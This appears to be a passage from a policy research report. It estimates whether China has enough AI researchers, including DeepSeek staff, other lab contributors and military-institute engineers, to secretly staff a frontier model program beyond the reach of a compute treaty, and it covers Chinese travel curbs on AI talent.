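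A program that used only home-trained staff would be smaller. The 2026 study found 145 authors with no foreign affiliation, and the 85 authors without a known career (356 minus 271) could raise that to at most 230. Both numbers, which include data labelers and business staff, exceed the low estimate of 100 people but fall short of 300. DeepSeek's models also may not count as frontier models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, V4 trailed its American competitors on benchmarks when it came out. DeepSeek's staff might therefore produce a model some months behind the best, but that model could still breach an agreement that capped computing power.

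DeepSeek does badly on the test of how many nationals are unknown abroad, because all 356 of its authors, including the home-trained ones, are named on public papers. Zegart and Johnston could classify 145 people as home-trained only because those people had published enough for OpenAlex to record where they worked. College Towns, written without special access, found code pages, professional profiles, academic pages or social media accounts for most of the core contributors it looked up. When Pan's work at DeepSeek became known, a senior scientist at the American chip company Nvidia, where Pan had been an intern, praised him by name on X.

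Outsiders know least about the 85 authors without a known career. This group grew from 22 of 223 authors, or about 10 percent, in 2025 to 24 percent in 2026. Many are probably recent graduates, judging by the ten authors in the first study who had published little. A foreign analyst would know their names and employer but little else, and a common surname with two initials may not be enough to find someone. Even so, an analyst seeking interviews with DeepSeek's staff could ask for them by the names on the papers. And 85 people, some of them not engineers, would be too few to staff even the smallest program.

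The least visible employees are those DeepSeek has hired since the V4 paper. If the company doubles in size, they could number 300 or more, and foreigners would learn their names only from the next paper, the employees' own profiles or contacts in the company. DeepSeek could also stop publishing papers or crediting people in them at any time, which would make new hires harder to identify, though the 356 names already in print would remain public.

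Moving well-known people out of DeepSeek would attract attention. The V4 paper marks ten contributors as having left. Within days of its release, a Chinese newspaper reported that at least five core research staff had left since the middle of 2025, and gave the fields they had worked in. If a dozen Key Team members disappeared from the next paper without turning up at another company, journalists and former colleagues would ask where they were.

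The government could avoid this by leaving them where they are. Staff who worked on a secret model inside DeepSeek would keep their desks, job titles and places on the author list of an open model, so nobody would seem to be missing. A state-backed fund was among the outside investors in DeepSeek's 2026 financing round, according to Perfil, though an investment does not by itself give the state control over what the staff work on. The drawback is that a treaty verifier would already have most of the names, and could ask to interview the people who knew about the secret model.

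A separate program could instead recruit from the same graduating classes as DeepSeek, before the students had published much or worked for an employer that foreigners watch. It would still need people to teach the recruits how to run thousands of chips, and many of the people who know how are on DeepSeek's author lists.

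## China's wider pool of researchers and its other leading labs

A covert program could recruit beyond DeepSeek and the graduating classes DeepSeek hires from. At least nine other Chinese companies train large AI models, and thousands of researchers in the country have published at the top AI conferences. Conference papers give a rough idea of the size of China's talent pool and how much of it trained there. Far fewer people have experience with large training runs, and most of those who are publicly known work for the companies.

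### Counting researchers by their conference papers

One common way to count leading AI researchers is to see who publishes at NeurIPS, a conference that rejects about three quarters of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, did this for the 2019 and 2022 conferences. According to its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo drew a random sample of accepted papers from each year (175 in 2019, with 675 authors, and 186 in 2022, with 867). It then searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages for each author's first degree, highest degree and current employer.

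MacroPolo assigns authors to the country where they earned their first degree. A Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American, and a Korean who went to college in Beijing counts as Chinese. Hong Kong counts as part of China. MacroPolo puts the margin of error at 7 percentage points for each conference as a whole, and it is wider for smaller groups, such as authors who studied abroad.

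The Economist has since analyzed the authors at the 2025 conference, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported the main results. The table puts them beside the MacroPolo figures, which come from MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) and from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
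| Authors with a Chinese first degree | 29% | 47% | 50% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 28% | about 37% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 37% | 55–60% (estimate) | nearly 70% |

Sheehan and Zhuang point out that the 2022 study gives no figure for how many Chinese graduates stayed, but the other numbers allow an estimate. If almost everyone working in China also took a first degree there, we can divide the 28 percent of authors who worked in China by the 47 percent with a Chinese first degree, which gives about 60 percent. The same sum gives 38 percent for 2019, when the reported figure was 37, and 74 percent for 2025, when it was nearly 70. The method runs slightly high, so the share in 2022 was probably between 55 and 60 percent. (The Economist seems to use a lower figure for 2019, about a third.)

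Returnees make up a small part of this group. About three fifths of the 2025 authors with a Chinese first degree stayed in China for graduate study. AI Domain News (2026), a blog that summarized The Economist's analysis, reports that among Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees, the share who returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. If the other two fifths all went abroad to study, then of every 100 such authors, 40 left, about 11 came back, and nearly 70 now work in China. Returnees would be about one in six of those working in China, or fewer if some of the 40 never went to graduate school.

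That is far below the proportion at DeepSeek, where 53.5 percent of authors with known careers had never held a foreign affiliation. However, the DeepSeek figure counts even a short research visit as time abroad, while the conference studies count only degrees. Most Chinese researchers who had already settled in America have stayed there (87 of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed up), so the rise in returns started from a low base.

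### What the conference figures leave out

Conference papers probably exaggerate China's strength in AI. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS 2025, with Google second. A count of people who had trained frontier models would look very different, because Chinese academics have more reason to publish at NeurIPS than American company researchers do, and the leading American labs now leave much of their best work unpublished.

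The same bias affects the share who stay in China. A Chinese-born researcher who joins OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the sample, while one who becomes a professor in Shanghai stays in it. In addition, nearly half of the researchers in China are still students, compared with about 30 percent in the West, and some of them will leave after graduating.

These biases matter less here than in a comparison of China with the United States, because a covert program needs only a few hundred people. A bigger problem is that a NeurIPS paper is poor evidence of engineering skill. MacroPolo deliberately takes no position on whether a country gains more from elite researchers or from a large body of engineers. The sample also leaves out anyone who has never published, and the people it does include are those a treaty verifier would list first.

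Tech Buzz China, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a second count in *Talent Flow View*. This page of its China AI Atlas, an online guide to the country's AI labs, covers 10,969 researchers with Chinese affiliations who published at NeurIPS or two similar conferences, ICML and ICLR, between 2020 and 2025. The China Research Collective, which did the analysis, sorted them by the estimated year of their doctorate and found 164 people for 2015 and 1,480 for 2025. Of those with doctorates from China, 79 percent now work there. Researchers who return from abroad tend to do so after seven to ten years, so many who left recently may still come back.

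The Atlas finds 596 Chinese doctorates in the 2025 group, or about 40 percent, which is fewer than The Economist's three fifths would suggest. Incomplete profiles and different definitions of who counts as Chinese could explain part of the gap. Still, under the middle estimate, a covert program would need 270 researchers and engineers without large-run experience, or about 2.5 percent of the 10,969. Even if only one in ten of the 10,969 had the right skills, China would have four times as many as it needed.

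### Are the other labs at the frontier?

Besides DeepSeek, the most prominent places to look for people with experience of large training runs are Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu (now also called Z.ai), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), MiniMax and Tencent. DeepSeek is not clearly the best of the seven. Its V4 model ranked fourteenth on a coding leaderboard, behind models from Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba (Tech Buzz China, 2026, *Forget the Leaderboard*).

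By the spring of 2026, Chinese models were close behind American ones. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Stanford University's AI Index, based on scores from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points. If Arena's points work like chess ratings, users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. However, Arena measures which answers people like, which is a loose guide to how well a model handles long or difficult work.

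Moonshot came closer in July with Kimi K3. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), the company said that K3 outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Artificial Analysis, an independent model tester, ranked K3 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks. K3 was therefore near the frontier at its release, although these comparisons do not cover later models.

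The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026) describes allegations that the company used restricted Nvidia chips and distilled Anthropic's models, meaning that it trained K3 partly on their outputs. The allegations have drawn scrutiny from senior US officials. Moonshot disputes that distillation explains K3's performance. If Moonshot did distill Anthropic's models, K3 is weaker evidence that the company could reach the frontier without an American model to copy. K3 would still be good evidence that Moonshot's engineers have experience with large training runs, because they had to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) whatever data they used.

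Like DeepSeek's staff, a team drawn from these labs would probably build a model slightly behind the best in the world, but that model could still breach an agreement.

### Where the founders and staff trained

Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, is a returnee. He graduated first in his class at Tsinghua and went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where, according to Caixin Global (2026), his advisers were Ruslan Salakhutdinov, then head of AI research at Apple, and William Cohen, a principal scientist at Google. He interned at Meta's AI laboratory and at Google Brain, and co-wrote Transformer-XL and XLNet, two widely cited papers on language models. Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) shows that he co-founded the start-up Recurrent AI in 2016, while still a student. He finished his doctorate in 2019, worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and founded Moonshot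 in 2023.

Sheehan and Zhuang write that Yang returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot, while MoneyWeek's *Yang Zhilin* dates his return to 2019. MoneyWeek gets the year of his doctorate wrong, but 2019 fits better with his job at the Beijing academy.

Yang founded the company with two friends from Tsinghua, Zhou Xinyu, who took charge of model training, and Zhang Yutao, who became chief technology officer. Yang would be too well known to join a covert program unnoticed. He has more than 20 papers with over 52,000 citations, and when K3 came out, Fortune (2026) reported that former colleagues at Carnegie Mellon were celebrating its success. But he has spent years working with engineers at Moonshot who may never have left China and are much harder for foreigners to identify.

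Other labs have hired their leaders from American companies more recently. Wu Yonghui, a former vice president at Google DeepMind, took over ByteDance's model team, Seed, in February 2025, and Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December, according to Tech Buzz China's *Lab directory*. Zhipu grew out of a Tsinghua research group, and its founders, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, were professors there. Tang had also advised Yang when Yang was an undergraduate. Former executives of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, founded MiniMax. Lin Junyang, who was Qwen's technical lead until March 2026, studied English and then linguistics, according to a Caixin Global profile (2026).

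| Lab | Founders or leaders | People profiled in the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Lin Junyang, technical lead until March 2026 | 6 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Yang Zhilin, from Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon, with two Tsinghua friends | 5 |
| Zhipu | Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, Tsinghua professors | 5 |
| ByteDance (Seed) | Wu Yonghui, from Google DeepMind | 8 |
| MiniMax | Former SenseTime executives | 4 |
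| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Yao Shunyu, from OpenAI | 9 |

The last column shows how little data there is. Tech Buzz China's *Fast context for a fast-moving field* gives a total of 61 people across all the labs, most of them leaders or well-known researchers. About 63 percent have a recorded link to a Chinese school. The others may have links that weren't recorded, since the Atlas depends on public résumés and press reports. Tsinghua appears 27 times, more than the next three universities combined.

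Leaders seem to have more foreign experience than their staff. The Wire China looked at 52 prominent people in Chinese AI, including company heads, investors, academics and officials, and found that around half had done graduate study in the West. Sixteen had worked for Microsoft in the United States or China. Tech Buzz China's *Key takeaways* lists at least 11 alumni of Microsoft Research Asia and calls it the top Western link, although the laboratory is in Beijing.

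Information on ordinary staff is worse. LLMpeople, an online directory of AI researchers, lists 157 names under *Alibaba Qwen*. Some entries give a university. According to the directory, Jin Xu, who leads Qwen's audio group, took both degrees in Beijing, and Zhen Ye, another Qwen researcher, has a doctorate from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Other entries list only the papers a person worked on. The directory's labels are also unreliable, since it files Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, under MiniMax and Moonshot as well.

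No one seems to have studied any of these six labs author by author, as Zegart and Johnston did with DeepSeek. The conference data suggest that most of their researchers also trained in China, but it is unknown how many of the engineers responsible for their largest runs did.

### How many people have large-run experience?

Tech Buzz China regards ten labs as active at the frontier: DeepSeek, the six above, StepFun, Xiaomi and Meituan. DeepSeek's V4 had about 300 contributors, Qwen3 had 177 and Kimi K2 had 168, for a total of 645. If the other seven labs have about 170 each, in line with Alibaba and Moonshot, they add 1,190, which gives a rough estimate of 1,835 across the ten labs.

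Not all of these people worked closely on a large training run, since the lists include specialists in data, testing and safety, and no lab reports how many did. Core contributors made up 30 percent of the full list for GPT-4 and 42 percent for Llama 3, so a third is a reasonable guess for these lists. The low estimate uses only the three labs with counts and assumes a share of 30 percent. The high estimate assumes that everyone who contributed to a model learned enough to be useful on the next one.

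| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 645 | 1,835 | 1,835 |
| Share with large-run experience | 30% | one third | all |
| People with large-run experience | about 190 | about 600 | about 1,800 |

The guess of a third is the weakest step. A core contributor may have spent a year cleaning data, and someone outside the core may have kept the chips running. Other errors push the total up or down. People change employers, so some appear on more than one list. For example, LLMpeople lists Tianyu Liu, who has a doctorate from Peking University, as a founding member of Tencent's Hunyuan team who later moved to Qwen and then to Kimi. Some of ByteDance's Seed team works in the San Francisco Bay Area, and some contributors are not Chinese citizens. But the estimate leaves out staff who have left the field, companies outside the ten such as Baidu, and infrastructure staff whom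 the contributor lists omit. ByteDance's team could also be much larger than 170.

None of this changes the result of the first test. The middle version of a covert program needs about 30 people with large-run experience, and China has 20 times as many by the middle estimate. Even the low estimate of 190 exceeds the 100 that the largest program would need, although the labs would notice losing that many.

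The second test is harder to pass because these estimates are based on people whose names companies have published. If the share of authors with untraceable careers were the same as at DeepSeek, about 145 of the 600 would be untraceable. The true number is probably lower, since such authors tend to be junior.

People who are never named on a paper, such as recent hires and many hardware engineers, would be more useful to a covert program. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined Chinese AI job postings in 2026 and found that start-ups that used to rent their computing power are beginning to build their own data centers. MiniMax was hiring people to help build its data centers and keep its systems reliable, and DeepSeek was advertising a data-center job in Inner Mongolia. This work teaches people to keep thousands of chips running and rarely leads to a publication. A program that needed 30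 experienced people unknown abroad would need the equivalent of one in twenty of the 600, which seems achievable.

Some may also work at companies that no longer attract much attention. Two labs that Tech Buzz China once tracked, Baichuan and 01.AI, have stopped competing to build frontier models. Baichuan turned to healthcare, and Alibaba absorbed 01.AI's model and infrastructure teams. An engineer who helped train Baichuan's general models and now works on a system for a children's hospital still has that experience, but a foreign analyst watching the ten active labs might overlook this engineer.

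The few people able to direct a whole project are the hardest to hide. Yang, Wu and Yao all have former colleagues in America, and even a leader who has not worked abroad can be conspicuous. Lin Junyang's resignation from Qwen, announced in a brief post on X, set off speculation across the industry. A covert program could quietly consult such people while they kept their public jobs, or promote engineers who had worked under them.

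## China's military universities and defense institutes

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, also employs skilled engineers at its own universities and research academies, and the state's weapons manufacturers employ more at dozens of research institutes. Much of the work there is classified, and the staff have less reason than a start-up's engineers to make themselves known abroad. If enough of them could help train a frontier model, the government could staff a secret program without recruiting the well-known researchers at DeepSeek and Moonshot.

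### What the institutions are

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), in Changsha, is the PLA's largest university for science and technology. Its engineers developed Tianhe-1A, once ranked the world's fastest supercomputer, and later helped build Tianhe-2, according to MDWiki's *National University of Defense Technology*. The US government restricted exports to NUDT in 2015 because its supercomputers had a part in nuclear weapons testing, according to Alex Joske's *Picking flowers, making honey* (2018), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra.

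The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's leading research institution. It coordinates research on doctrine and new technology for all the armed forces, according to ASPI's *China Defence Universities Tracker*, an online database of Chinese institutions that do military or security research.

The "Seven Sons of National Defence" are public universities that admit civilian students: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. They answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also oversees the defense industry. Joske (2019) argued that "defence universities" describes them more accurately than "civilian universities". About half of their research spending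 goes to defense, and all seven are allowed to take part in top-secret weapons projects.

The state defense groups are large manufacturers, such as China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes military electronics, and China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which builds missiles. Their research institutes are the least visible of these institutions, and *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that many have little public profile. One exception is CETC's Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, which advertises its command systems online. US officials say it has helped develop and acquire AI chips for the Chinese military.

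### Where the graduates go

Using employment reports published by Chinese universities, Joske found that more than 10,000 graduates of the Seven Sons join the defense research sector each year, just under 30 percent of those who find jobs. At some of the seven, about half of the PhD graduates who find jobs join that sector.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a lower number in *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, which draws on 2019 employment data from 45 elite universities. State defense groups directly hired 6,000 graduates from 29 of them, and three quarters of those hires, about 4,500, came from the Seven Sons. This figure is probably lower than 10,000 mostly because CSET counted only direct hires by the defense groups.

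The middle version of a covert program would include 270 people without large-run experience, about 3 percent of one year's intake by Joske's count and 6 percent by CSET's. But neither study counted AI specialists, and many of these graduates must have trained to design aircraft, ships, missiles or radar. The Seven Sons do teach machine learning. US technology companies set up joint programs with them in 2018 and 2019, 13 companies in all, mainly to train faculty and write courses on machine learning, big data and chip design.

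The state also commits some students to defense work before they graduate. Every year 2,000 students receive a national defense scholarship, paid for by a defense group or the nuclear weapons program, and must then work for the sponsor for five years. A scholarship recipient who goes straight into a secret project after graduating has no previous employer who would notice the move.

### Scientists the military sent abroad

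Some of China's military scientists have trained abroad. Joske estimated in 2018 that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers, not counting medical staff, to foreign universities since 2007. He started from an August 2013 article in the *People's Daily*, which reported that NUDT had sent 1,600 "in recent years". Joske assumed that this meant since 2007, which gives about 230 a year and well over 2,000 by 2018. NUDT accounted for about 80 percent of the papers that PLA scientists wrote with foreign colleagues, and he assumed that it also accounted for 80 percent of the scientists sent abroad, which gave him the total for the whole PLA.

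The 1,600 figure is the weak point in Joske's estimate. In the same month, the *PLA Daily* reported that NUDT had sent a little over 600 people abroad in recent years. The newspapers may have counted different groups or periods, but if not, the lower figure would reduce the PLA's total to about 1,000. Joske writes that a second set of data supports his estimate, but he withheld it for fear that someone would take the information offline.

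About half of the travelers were doctoral students, whom an analyst can usually find through their papers. The others went as visiting scholars for up to a year, and few of them left traces online. If Joske's total is right, a thousand or so military scientists have worked in foreign laboratories and would be hard to find online, though their hosts met them and immigration offices handled their visas. A larger group never left China. NUDT admitted about 260 military doctoral students in 2016 and sent about 100 abroad that year, so roughly 60 percent of its new military PhDs were probably trained at home.

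Some of the travelers hid their employer. Joske identified two dozen new cases, including scientists who claimed to come from the Zhengzhou Information Science and Technology Institute, which seems to exist only in name. Authors using that name have published more than 1,300 papers. Joske exposed the institute through a Chinese journal article whose Chinese text placed the author at the PLA Information Engineering University, while its English abstract named the Zhengzhou institute.

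A false employer can work as cover for years. Hu Xiaoxiang, a missile researcher, wrote five papers on hypersonic vehicles at a Norwegian university, listing another institute that existed only on paper, before Norway expelled him in 2015. But the scientists published under their real names, so anyone who realized the employer was fake could list them. A covert program would also have to hide its people, which means keeping them from publishing at all.

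The PLA chose people it trusted and watched them closely. All 200 NUDT students and researchers abroad in 2013 reportedly belonged to the Communist Party, which set up overseas branches for them. The *PLA Daily* claimed that everyone NUDT had sent abroad in recent years came home on time. The newspaper belongs to the military, but Joske found no reason to doubt the claim. This record suggests that the PLA can pick reliable people for sensitive work. It is less encouraging for a frontier AI program because the travelers worked in fields such as navigation, cryptography and quantum physics. Joske's data also end in 2017.

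### What the military pays for

McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, then looked more closely at the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts. Their definition of AI is wide and covers drones, simulators and logistics systems as well as language models.

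| Type of supplier | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed contract | Contracts with no disclosed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies, including the defense groups | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Companies that report no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Universities and research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

The defense groups' own research institutes won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half the value in the first row. The Seven Sons won 114 contracts, 33 of which went to Northwestern Polytechnical University. One of that university's contracts paid almost $700,000 to design and test "a certain model algorithm".

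These sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier model. At a rental price of two dollars an hour per chip, the final training run for DeepSeek's V3 alone would cost about $5.6 million, and an average university contract would cover less than 3 percent of that. A few contracts could have paid for most of such a run. The Nanjing institute won one worth $5.1 million, but it was for an information system that gathers and uses large amounts of data.

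McFaul and colleagues used only public notices and warn that they almost certainly underestimate what the military buys. A secret training program is very unlikely to appear in an open tender, and a military university that used its own staff and computers would need no contract for the work. The notices are therefore good evidence of what ordinary units want but poor evidence about secret projects.

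Hardware purchases would matter more. Since 2022, at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids to supply institutions that the US has blacklisted for military ties, including five of the Seven Sons, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, though the records did not show that every deal included them. Universities also need such chips for ordinary research, so the purchases would point to a large training run only if thousands of chips went to one place.

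### The military adapts civilian models

Public evidence shows the PLA mainly using language models that others have trained. Chinese researchers adapted Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a model for military intelligence work with public sources (*Sovereign Large Language Models*, 2025). The PLA then came to favor DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025).

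In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a 2025 study for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Cheung and Lau found dozens of procurement documents over six months for tools built on DeepSeek. Private firms won most of the work. Military scientists also evaluated DeepSeek's models, which were built outside their own institutions. Researchers at NUDT wrote papers in favor of adopting the models, while researchers at a PLA artillery academy objected that R1 was too big for small drones and that V3 sometimes gave dangerously aggressive tactical advice.

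ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui asked for a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek "and other large models". Two US House committees reported in November 2026 that China's military had also looked at running Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

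Military researchers train their own models, but usually small ones. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that researchers at military and security-linked institutions had distilled models from OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Distillation yields a specialized model that can run locally without the computing power a frontier model needs. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) calls it a shortcut. Distillation teaches researchers to prepare data and adjust a model, which is useful in post-training, but gives them no practice working with thousands of chips.

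Even the best-known dedicated military model, Tianji, comes from a private company, DataExa of Xiamen. DataExa launched it in 2023 and sells it in several sizes. The largest has 130 billion parameters or slightly more, about a twentieth as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a newsletter article based on the company's own material, lists NUDT and the Academy of Military Sciences among DataExa's customers. It does not establish whether DataExa trained Tianji from scratch or adapted another company's model.

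The PLA's reliance on civilian models does not prove that it has nobody who can build one. DeepSeek and Alibaba give their models away, so even a military with excellent engineers would have good reason to use them, and a unit in Anhui would not know about a secret project elsewhere. The government has also had little reason to hide a frontier model, because no treaty yet forbids China from building one openly. The tenders and papers do show that the military's known AI researchers have been gaining experience with finished models, but a covert program would need people who have made them.

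### How strong is the case for a hidden reserve?

Supercomputing is the best argument that China's military universities could staff a secret frontier AI program. Staff on a machine like Tianhe-1A, built by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), have to keep thousands of processors working together on a single calculation, as they would in a large training run. A good NUDT systems engineer could probably learn the infrastructure side of AI training quickly. However, engineers don't learn how to mix training data or tell why a model has stopped improving by simulating nuclear explosions. They learn these skills from earlier training runs.

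Secrecy is the other advantage. By 2017, more than 150 Chinese universities held security credentials that let them take part in classified weapons projects, and had rules for managing research and staff. It would not be unusual for a young engineer to stop publishing after joining a defense institute, though it might attract notice at a company like DeepSeek.

Foreigners know these institutions well, though. ASPI's database lists 186 institutions, many with ratings for risk and secrecy, and Harvard Kennedy School (2024) published a study of the Seven Sons' scientific papers and their work with American universities. Their researchers often publish with foreigners. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found more than 700 papers that acknowledged Pentagon support and had co-authors tied to China's defense research base (*Fox in the Henhouse*). *Understanding LLMs* (Liu, He et al., 2024),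 a survey of how to train and run language models, lists eight authors from Northwestern Polytechnical University and five from the University of Georgia. All eight appear with their departments, so a treaty verifier could quickly add them to a list.

NUDT's supercomputing leaders are also known abroad. Yang Xuejun, who ran the Tianhe-1A program and later headed the Academy of Military Sciences, worked extensively with the University of New South Wales. Other NUDT scientists worked on cloud computing with Australia's national research agency.

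Catalogs of China's military universities and defense institutes list the institutions but not their staff. An analyst may know that CETC has a 54th Research Institute, and that the US has blacklisted it, without knowing the name of anyone who works there. The catalogs are also incomplete. In a study of American cooperation with Chinese defense laboratories, CRSI (2026) points out that many laboratories outside the official defense category also run classified programs. Still, a verifier can use the catalogs to decide which buildings to watch and which employers to ask about, so a defense institute is a riskier place to put a secret program than an anonymous office park. The program could still hire the institute's staff and house them elsewhere.

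Defense institutions therefore help China most with the second test, by supplying engineers whom foreigners cannot name. They add few people with experience of large training runs, who are mostly in the companies. A program with 30 such veterans and 270 recruits from NUDT, the Seven Sons and the defense groups would be far harder to trace than one made up of DeepSeek's authors, but it would still have to recruit the 30 veterans, probably from the companies.

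The military already has contact with the companies. ASPI's 2025 update of its tracker shows rapid growth in research centers at Chinese universities that work on both civilian and military technology and have links to large technology companies. The House committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. Nobody has disclosed what they discussed, and the visits may have been about buying software. The military could train young engineers by sending them to work at a lab for a year, but American investigators learned of the Zhipu visits and might discover such an arrangement too.

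### What evidence would show a hidden team

The clearest sign that a defense institution had trained its own frontier model would be a military model about as good as the best civilian ones but not derived from any of them. Short of that, a paper, patent or doctoral thesis from the institution might describe its own large training run, including how many chips it used, how long it took and what failed. A team that had only adapted DeepSeek would have no such details to report. A verifier could also look for several thousand AI chips, and the fast network needed to link them, going to a single defense site. Small purchases spread over many units would better fit everyday use of finished models.

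Personnel records could also provide evidence of a secret program. Defense institutes might advertise for people with pre-training experience, or engineers might leave DeepSeek or ByteDance for institutes that publish nothing. One such move would be weak evidence, but a dozen within a year from teams that run large clusters would be hard to explain by chance.

The main findings of ASPI, CSET and the Jamestown Foundation include no evidence of a hidden team. This is only weak evidence that there isn't one, because none of the three set out to find it. ASPI cataloged institutions, CSET studied public contracts, and Jamestown's Cheung and Lau looked at how the military uses DeepSeek. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which draws on thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals, recommends that analysts keep monitoring such sources for changes in what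 the military wants. Monitoring would reveal an institute that began openly buying equipment for large training runs, but not one that bought it through classified orders. Foreign intelligence agencies may know more.

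## China's exit and contact controls on AI researchers

Foreigners often get to know Chinese researchers when they go abroad for a conference, a job or a year in a foreign laboratory. Since early 2025 the Chinese government has made such trips harder for people who work on AI. Published law sets out some of the government's powers, but most of what outsiders know about how it treats AI researchers comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

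### From advice to approval

On February 28, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Executives in AI, robotics and similar industries were to visit the US and its allies only when necessary. Those who went had to report their plans before leaving and, once back, what they had done and whom they had met (Timsina, 2025, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*). Officials feared that travelers would reveal how far China had progressed, or that a foreign government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip.

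Chinese authorities advised AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the US but did not ban the trips outright. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* reports that officials issued the advice in Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had just declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris.

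In March 2025, insiders said that DeepSeek employees who worked on AI models had to hand in their passports. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, it was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered this, or how many people it affected. DeepSeek then had about 130 employees.

In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before going abroad. China had long restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and heads of state-owned companies, but such restrictions were unusual at private firms. Some engineers at private firms already had to report their trips, though they did not always need permission. According to Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times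 as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose people by how important they seem to the country, not only by rank or employer.

Companies seem to enforce some of these controls themselves. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes employers asking top engineers for their passports, saying that their work may involve state or commercial secrets. Some employers call this company policy, and others call it government guidance.

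On September 28, 2026, Bloomberg reported that China had extended the controls to spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who needed Beijing's approval even for short trips. Officials had already notified several people and planned to add more over time, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). *中美AI競賽｜人才「保衛戰」燒向家人？*, the Hong Kong news site HK01's reprint of an article from the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026), quotes Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, who found the change alarming partly because, as far as he knew, China had not covered relatives before. Bloomberg, however, says that families of the nuclear scientists and state executives already faced similar limits.

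The Journal and Bloomberg each found their own sources, so there is good reason to believe the curbs exist, but their extent is unknown. The reports don't say how many people are affected, what the lowest rank covered is, how often officials refuse a request, or what happens to someone who travels without asking. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether the family rule applied to everyone on the list. China's industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's questions.

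### The Manus affair

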